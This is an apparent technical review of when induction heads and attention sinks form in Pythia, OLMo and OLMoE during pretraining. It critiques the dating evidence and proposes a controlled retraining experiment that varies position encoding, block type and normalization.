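The test for induction uses 256-token sequences. A random pair A B appears once among random filler, and the sequence ends with a second A. Xu divides a head's attention to B by a baseline for the other tokens, and counts the head as an induction head if the ratio is at least 50. At that threshold, B receives roughly 16% to 20% of the head's attention, depending on how the baseline is calculated. For attention sinks, the ratio for the first token must be at least 30.

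| First sampled checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| any weights | 0.002 billion | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| at least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| at least 10% of heads as sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| at least 50% of heads as sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

None of the three induction dates shows when the circuit formed. Xu's sample for Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, and the date of 6 billion tokens is the first checkpoint after that gap. A separate check of background noise in the same paper includes step 1,000, where the strongest head already had a ratio of 125. The head that later became the strongest had a ratio of 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. Pythia 1B therefore crossed the threshold of 50 between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1.1 and 2.1 billion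 tokens.

This date is consistent with the other evidence. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* places Pythia's induction heads at around step 1,000, and the batch-and-context law gives step 390 for the start of the rise. The dates differ because some studies date the start of the rise and others date the point at which the score is high.

OLMoE already has induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed earlier. The figures for OLMo 1B conflict. The table gives three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but the text dates induction to about 10 billion. Another table lists one of the three final induction heads at 2 billion tokens, two at 10 billion and all three only at the end of training. Xu also states that OLMo never loses an induction head. If so, and if the final circuit has just three heads, OLMo can't have had three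 at 23 billion tokens and gained another later. The account with one head at 2 billion tokens best fits the reported one-third overlap between the early and final circuits. On that reading, OLMo's first public checkpoint already contains an induction head, and there is no sign that OLMo was slower than Pythia to form one.

### What the three-model comparison can isolate

Xu describes Pythia versus OLMo as a comparison of training text, and OLMo versus OLMoE as a comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models. But Pythia and OLMo also differ in block type, head size and use of RoPE, and OLMoE has QK-norm, which OLMo 1B lacks.

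The corpus labels are doubtful as well. Xu lists both OLMo and OLMoE as trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages, and cites Groeneveld and colleagues for OLMo. But Groeneveld and colleagues trained the first OLMo models on Dolma, and the 0724 revision used a revised mix. If that mix was a version of Dolma, OLMo and OLMoE did not share a corpus, and the differences between them could come from the training text as much as from OLMoE's mixture-of-experts layers. Researchers should check the OLMo label against the model's documentation before relying on it.

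Chance is another possible explanation, since there is only one run of each model. The sample is also smaller than the paper's headline figure of 30 runs suggests, because Xu examined 10 Pythia checkpoints and only 8 OLMoE checkpoints, according to the limitations section.

### Attention sinks come later

The sink results are easier to interpret because the share of heads that were sinks grew over a long period that the checkpoints cover well. In Pythia 1B, the share was 11% at 6 billion tokens, 30% at 21 billion, 46% at 80 billion and 58% at the end of training. In OLMo 1B, it was zero at 52 billion tokens, 7% at 117 billion, 70% at 264 billion and 81% at the end. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion, then more slowly to 76%.

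The text of *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* contradicts these figures. It states that sinks appear later in Pythia than in the other two models, and that OLMo's first sink appears at 10 billion tokens. But the tables show no OLMo sinks at 23 or 52 billion tokens, and Xu reports elsewhere that heads that become sinks remain sinks. The tables, which show sinks in Pythia long before they appear in OLMo, are more reliable here because their layer-by-layer counts add up to the reported percentages.

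Batch size doesn't explain this gap, since Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both process about 2.1 million tokens per step. Learning rate might, because Sun and colleagues greatly changed the share of sinks by changing only the peak rate. The corpus, the block type and the normalization are also possible causes. Head size is less likely, since smaller heads meant fewer sinks in those experiments, but OLMo has smaller heads than Pythia and ends up with more sinks.

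OLMo's increase is faster than the other two models', and Xu calls it a sharp phase transition. However, the jump from 7% to 70% happens between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart. OLMo's developers saved checkpoints far more often than this, so measuring the ones in between could show whether the change was sudden or took most of that interval.

OLMo had strong induction heads before any of its heads counted as a sink, and Pythia still had no sinks at step 512, when the score of its future top induction head had begun to rise. So although attention to the first token can lower a head's prefix-matching score, it's unlikely to determine when induction begins in these two models. It could still lower the scores of induction heads later in training, once most of the heads around them have become sinks.

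### Heads that stop doing induction

The set of heads that perform induction often changes between early training and the end. Xu compared the first set of heads to pass the threshold with the final set. Their overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was about one third in all three models. In OLMo, the overlap was low because more heads joined later. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also dropped out. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at its first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end.

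Xu tested whether the former induction heads still mattered by removing them. Removing three such heads in Pythia lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10 percentage points at the early checkpoint, but had no harmful effect at the end, when all three had become sinks. One of OLMoE's former induction heads had instead begun attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3 points. Removing another OLMoE head, which had always attended this way and had never passed the induction test, had a similar effect.

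That second head illustrates how a circuit can include heads that a prefix-matching test doesn't detect. It attends as the first head in the position-copying route would, but the experiment doesn't show that OLMoE uses that route. Accuracy on the test was only 4% to 5% at the final checkpoints, so these effects are measured against a low baseline.

A study that identifies induction heads in the finished model and traces them back through training can date induction too late, because it misses early induction heads that have since become attention sinks. Taking the best induction head at each checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

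### How measurement changes the date

The dates for Pythia 1B alone range from under one billion to 80 billion tokens, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Date for Pythia 1B |
|---|---|
| Start of the rise, from the batch-and-context law | 0.82 billion tokens |
| First head with a ratio of 50, including the extra checkpoint at step 1,000 | between 1.1 and 2.1 billion |
| At least three heads with a ratio of 50, in Xu's main sample | 6 billion |
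| All of the final induction heads present | 80 billion |

The step at which an induction score crosses a fixed threshold depends on both when the score starts to rise and how fast it rises. Suppose the scores in two models both start to rise from zero at step 400, one by 0.1 per 100 steps and the other by 0.05. The first reaches 0.3 at step 700 and the second at step 1,000. Different amounts of repetition in the training corpora could cause this difference in speed, and so could QK-norm if it limits attention to the target.

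The estimated step at which induction heads form also depends on which measure is used, and the gap between measures varies from model to model. Aoyama and colleagues fitted one formula for the prefix-matching score and another for how often the model's top prediction was the correct repeated token. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64, the correct-prediction formula gives a step about five times later than the prefix-matching formula does. For Pythia's settings, it gives step 450, compared with about 410 from the prefix-matching formula before its exponents are rounded.

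The same head scores lower on longer test sequences. Suppose a match raises the target's logit 5 nats above every other token's. With a block of 50 random tokens, a position in the second copy can attend to about 75 tokens on average, and the target gets 67% of the attention. With a block of 1,000, the position can attend to about 1,500 tokens, and the target gets 9%. To reach a score of 0.3, the match must add about 3.5 nats in the short test and 6.5 in the long one. If matches strengthen gradually during training, the long test will date the head's formation later in any model, and ALiBi's distance penalty would widen the gap.

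The studies also use different forms of test. Xu's sequences repeat only one pair of tokens, so a head has one matching token to go by, while a repeated block provides several before the target. Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching to include heads that match on recent tokens as well as the current one, and such heads could do better on a repeated block than on a single pair.

A fair comparison between Pythia and OLMo 1B would use the same test and threshold at the same token counts. OLMo's public checkpoints start at about 2 billion tokens, and by then Pythia 1B also has strong induction heads. Without Pythia's earlier checkpoints, both models would show induction from the first checkpoint, and it would be impossible to tell which formed it first.

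## Training the same model with one part changed

Comparing released models can't isolate how a single design choice affects when a circuit forms, because any two families differ in several choices at once. Editing a trained model doesn't answer the question either. Converting a few sensitive layers of trained GPT-2-large to parallel blocks did far more harm than training similar models with parallel blocks from the start. The only direct test is to change one part, retrain the model from scratch on the same text, and compare when the circuit forms in each run.

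### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They let each attention head mix every key with the key one position earlier:

k′(j) = σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j − 1)

Each head has its own trained number α, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key. Olsson and colleagues called the key resulting from this formula a "smeared key".

Suppose a text contains "Mira Voss", and a head has learned σ(α) = 0.1. Then 90% of the key at "Voss" comes from "Mira". When "Mira" occurs again, its query matches that key, and the value at that position still carries "Voss". A single head can therefore perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

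Olsson and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models on about 10 billion tokens, with a context of 8,192 tokens. Each smeared model had an ordinary control, trained the same way on the same examples in the same order. They saved the models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, and looked for the phase change, the short period in which induction heads form and a model suddenly gets better at using earlier text.

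The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while its control never did. Both two-layer models went through it, but the one with smeared keys did so earlier. The main text claims the same for larger models, although the model description lists only these two sizes.

The models were trained on the same text with the same schedule, so the new keys are the best explanation for why induction appeared earlier. Chance could also explain the two-layer result, which compares one smeared-key model with one control. It is unlikely to explain the one-layer result, because an ordinary one-layer model can't build the circuit. Architecture can therefore affect whether and when induction appears.

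The two-layer result also bears on which half of the circuit takes longer to learn. Smeared keys supply the previous token without the model having to learn an attention pattern. If the matching step alone determined when the circuit forms, smearing should have made little difference. However, smearing probably makes matching easier too. The head compares its query with an ordinary key for "Mira", whereas in the usual circuit it has to match a copy that another head wrote into the residual stream in a different form.

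None of the open families uses smeared keys. RoPE and ALiBi can make a previous-token head easier to learn, but the model still has to learn it and connect it to a later head, so they probably have a smaller effect than smeared keys on when the circuit forms.

### Restricting how a head computes its logits

Artificial restrictions can also delay induction. For *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li Hengyu trained two-layer models without MLPs, using either learned positions or RoPE. Some models could learn any query and key weights, while others had a penalty that discouraged certain solutions. Each version had five random seeds.

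One penalty pushed the combined query-key matrix W towards symmetry. If W is symmetric, swapping the two input vectors doesn't change the logit, so position 8 gives position 7 the same score that position 7 would give position 8. A model with learned positions can still form a previous-token head because the causal mask hides later tokens, but only through a solution that doesn't depend on direction. Under RoPE, the rotation can make the logit depend on direction even when W is symmetric.

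Every restricted model still learned induction, but significantly later than the unrestricted models. The push towards symmetry slowed the models with learned positions by a factor of 2.9. A change to the attention logit can therefore greatly change when induction forms without changing what the finished model can do, at least in very small models.

These penalties don't correspond to a design choice in any released family. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* also cites concurrent work that compares how induction forms under different position encodings in toy models. No one appears to have made the same comparison in language models trained on ordinary text.

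### One task under six position encodings

In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, with six layers and 16 heads per layer, using six treatments of position: RoPE, ALiBi, absolute positions, random position vectors, NoPE and a relative bias. The relative bias adds a trained number for each distance to the attention logit. They averaged the results over five seeds.

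In the first task, a sequence contained two trigger words, and the model had to classify the distance between them. This required recognising the words and comparing their positions. In the second, the model had to count how often words from a set of 20 occurred, so their order did not matter.

The model with RoPE learned the distance task fastest and reached 92.6% accuracy. The model with absolute positions came second, the one with ALiBi struggled, and the ones with relative bias and NoPE failed to learn it. So the encoding affected how quickly a model learned a task that combines content with distance. But a language model gets a different training signal, because it predicts every next token and can improve its predictions in many ways besides measuring distances.

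Gu and colleagues then set the output of one head at a time to zero. In the RoPE model, removing one head in the first layer lowered accuracy on the distance task by about 60%, and removing any other head had little effect. An eight-layer model showed the same pattern. Under ALiBi and the relative bias, the effects were spread across heads. With absolute positions, some heads in the early layers mattered much more than others.

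No head stood out in the NoPE model, but its accuracy was only 3.5%, so it could hardly fall further. The scattered patterns are also hard to interpret, because the models that produced them did much worse than the RoPE model. A fair comparison of how encodings affect the division of work between heads would need models that solve the task about equally well.

The critical head's layer also varied. When Gu and colleagues added absolute positions to the RoPE model, the pattern disappeared from the first layer and reappeared in deeper ones. In models where only some heads used RoPE, the critical head was sometimes in the second or third layer. One or two RoPE heads were enough for near-maximum accuracy.

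In another version, every head had both a rotated and an unrotated part. No single head was indispensable, and accuracy on the distance task was 88.3%. Pythia's heads also combine rotated and unrotated dimensions, so Pythia may be less likely to depend on a single head than a model with fully rotated heads. But the tested version also compressed its queries and keys, which Pythia doesn't do.

Gu and colleagues support the RoPE pattern with a proof that one head's small lead grows as gradients pass back through the layers. For ALiBi, they prove that gradients can cancel instead. They do this by constructing a batch of examples where the gradients cancel, so the proof doesn't show that this happens on ordinary text.

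These experiments raise a problem for working out when circuits form. If one encoding concentrates a function in one head and another spreads it over ten, the highest score of any single head will rise sooner in the first model, even if both models learn the function at the same rate. The experiments don't identify the critical head as a previous-token head or follow it through training.

Matched pre-training runs on ordinary text show smaller differences between encodings. *AdaRoPE* (2026) changed only the position encoding in models of several sizes and designs. ALiBi's average over seven benchmarks was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than RoPE's in three of four pairs of runs, and 1.1 points lower in the fourth. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), ALiBi did somewhat worse than RoPE in a 259-million-parameter model, but both performed best at an intermediate context length. These scores,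 like most results from the 148-million-parameter ALiBi and RoPE runs, come from finished models, so they don't show when any circuit formed.

### Pythia, Mamba and RWKV on the same text

Michaelov and colleagues made a much larger change when they trained the Parc ("parallel architecture") models, which are a 160M Pythia, a 130M Mamba and a 169M RWKV. Each of the six seeds sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text, and all three architectures use the same tokenizer.

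The models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 (42 million tokens) onward. At this batch size and context length, induction heads should start to form after about ten times as many tokens. The models therefore agreed before the Pythia models are likely to have had an induction circuit, so their agreement isn't evidence that they formed the same one.

Much of the early agreement probably comes from word frequency, because two models that have mostly learned which words are common will make similar predictions whatever mechanisms they use. Michaelov and colleagues predicted each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, the probability of short word sequences in the training text, and how similar a word is to its context. When frequency's influence peaked, these three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model.

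A correlation over all words can also miss a circuit that affects only a few of them. Suppose two models assign identical log-probabilities to 99% of the test words, and induction raises one model's log-probability by two standard deviations on the remaining 1%. The correlation would still be about 0.98.

Similar behaviour doesn't imply that circuits form at similar steps either. Michaelov and colleagues found that all models went through the same phases, following word frequency first and longer word sequences later. Models trained on OpenWebText generally entered these phases in fewer steps than the original Pythia models, although Pythia processed four times as many tokens per step. The batch-and-context law predicts the opposite order for induction heads, which would start forming at step 390 in Pythia and at about step 780 in the OpenWebText models. Differences between the corpora could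 explain part of this mismatch, but the phases are clearly a poor substitute for measuring the heads.

### A near-matched pair that is already public

Comparing the Parc-Pythia models with the GPT-2 replications makes them more useful for finding when circuits form, because both sets share the same corpus, batch size and context length. The law by Aoyama and colleagues therefore predicts that circuits start forming at the same point in both, at about 0.41 billion tokens or step 780.

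The checkpoints cover this period. Michaelov and colleagues analysed the GPT-2 replications at steps 400, 800, 1,000 and 2,000, among others. The checkpoints of each Parc-Pythia run are 55 steps apart on average. There are six Parc-Pythia runs and four usable seeds of each GPT-2 size. One GPT-2 medium run had a known fault, so Michaelov and colleagues left out that seed at both sizes.

Anyone could measure prefix-matching scores in these models without training anything. In the repeated runs by Aoyama and colleagues, the time of circuit formation varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to about 16%. With that much variation, comparing six runs with four would reliably detect only a difference of about a quarter (190 steps) or more. This would still improve on the current evidence, which does not rule out a twofold difference.

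Comparing the two models can't show what causes a difference in when induction starts, because they differ in both architecture and tokenizer. Even if induction starts at the same step in both, the design choices could have effects that cancel out, such as RoPE making it start earlier while another difference delays it.

### A factorial experiment at 160 million parameters

Researchers could separate the causes by training a model for each combination of the main design choices. Parc-Pythia, which has 12 layers and 64-dimensional heads, is a convenient starting point.

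| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Position encoding | RoPE on a quarter of each head, ALiBi, learned positions, NoPE |
| Block | parallel, sequential |
| Normalization | pre-norm; pre-norm with QK-norm; output norm with QK-norm |

The table omits output norm without QK-norm because larger models with that combination diverged in training. It gives 24 designs. With six seeds each and 4,000 steps per run, the experiment needs 144 runs and about 302 billion tokens, roughly as many as EleutherAI used to train a single Pythia model.

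Every run should use the same corpus and tokenizer, a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024 tokens. Runs with the same seed should train on the same text in the same order, as the Parc models did. The ALiBi models should cap the penalty at 87 nats, as Schröder and colleagues did in one version, to rule out an effect of rounding.

The learning-rate schedule needs the same care. Olsson and colleagues' small models went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, but the batch-and-context law gives less than 0.4 billion for their settings. The delay may be because their learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, but their context of 8,192 tokens was also far longer than any used to fit the law. Using the same schedule for every model could still favour one design, because QK-norm allows higher learning rates. Some of the runs should therefore be repeated at half and twice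 the learning rate.

Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps up to step 2,000, then every 100 steps, would date the start of induction to within about 10 million tokens. The spacing that Aoyama and colleagues used in this period would leave gaps of 191 steps, too wide to detect a modest effect. If induction hasn't started by step 4,000, as could happen with NoPE, the run should continue.

Previous-token scores on random tokens would show when the first half of the circuit forms. Researchers should measure prefix-matching scores on repeated blocks of 50 and 500 tokens, since ALiBi may affect long gaps differently from short ones. For both scores, they should record the highest value for any one head and the total over all heads, in case some encodings spread the behavior across several heads. They should also note the step at which each score starts to rise and the step at which it reaches half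 its final value.

The experiment also needs a measure that doesn't depend on individual heads. Aoyama and colleagues recorded how highly the model ranked the correct token in the second copy of a random sequence. This rank improves before accuracy does, because accuracy counts only the model's top prediction. They also measured how much each head directly raises the correct token's logit. That measure is harder to compare across types of normalization because output norm rescales all the heads in a layer together.

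A shift in the previous-token score alone is not enough to show that the changed part affects when induction starts, because the matching step could still determine the timing.

| Change | Would support an effect on induction | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE to learned positions | Previous-token and prefix-matching scores both rise later | Only the previous-token score rises later |
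| RoPE to ALiBi | Induction starts earlier for short repeats or later for long ones | Same start for both lengths, despite early previous-token attention |
| RoPE to NoPE | Both scores rise later, and the circuit uses deeper layers | The circuit uses deeper layers but starts at the same step |
| Parallel to sequential | A consistent shift under all four encodings | Same start, with heads in similar layers |
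| Adding QK-norm | The rise starts at a different step | Only the slope or the final score changes |

QK-norm could plausibly bring the start forward at this size, because it enlarges the first attention logits of narrow models.

A statistically insignificant difference would not show that a design choice has no effect, but its confidence interval can be compared with the effect of batch size. In the runs by Aoyama and colleagues, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences moved the start of induction by 16%. If the whole 95% interval for an architectural effect lies within 16% of zero, that choice matters less than this fourfold change in batch size. With a standard deviation of 16% between seeds, comparing two encodings across all blocks and normalizations would give an interval of about 7.5%, or 60 steps, either way. Comparing the two block types would give about 5% either way.

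These averages could hide effects that depend on how the parts are combined. For example, parallel blocks might delay induction only with learned position embeddings, if the first MLP in a sequential model helps process them. Unlike an experiment that changes one part of a single baseline, a factorial design can detect this.

Six control runs with smeared keys would check that the measures can detect a change known to make induction appear earlier. A second control, with six runs for each encoding (24 in total), would fix one first-layer head so that it always attends exactly one token back. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tried this substitution in trained two-layer models, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. It reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head.

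Fixing the previous-token head from the start of training would test how a positional encoding affects when induction starts. If induction started at different steps under the four encodings, but at the same step once the head was fixed, the encodings must have affected the timing through that head. If the differences remained, the encodings must also affect matching or the connection between the two heads.
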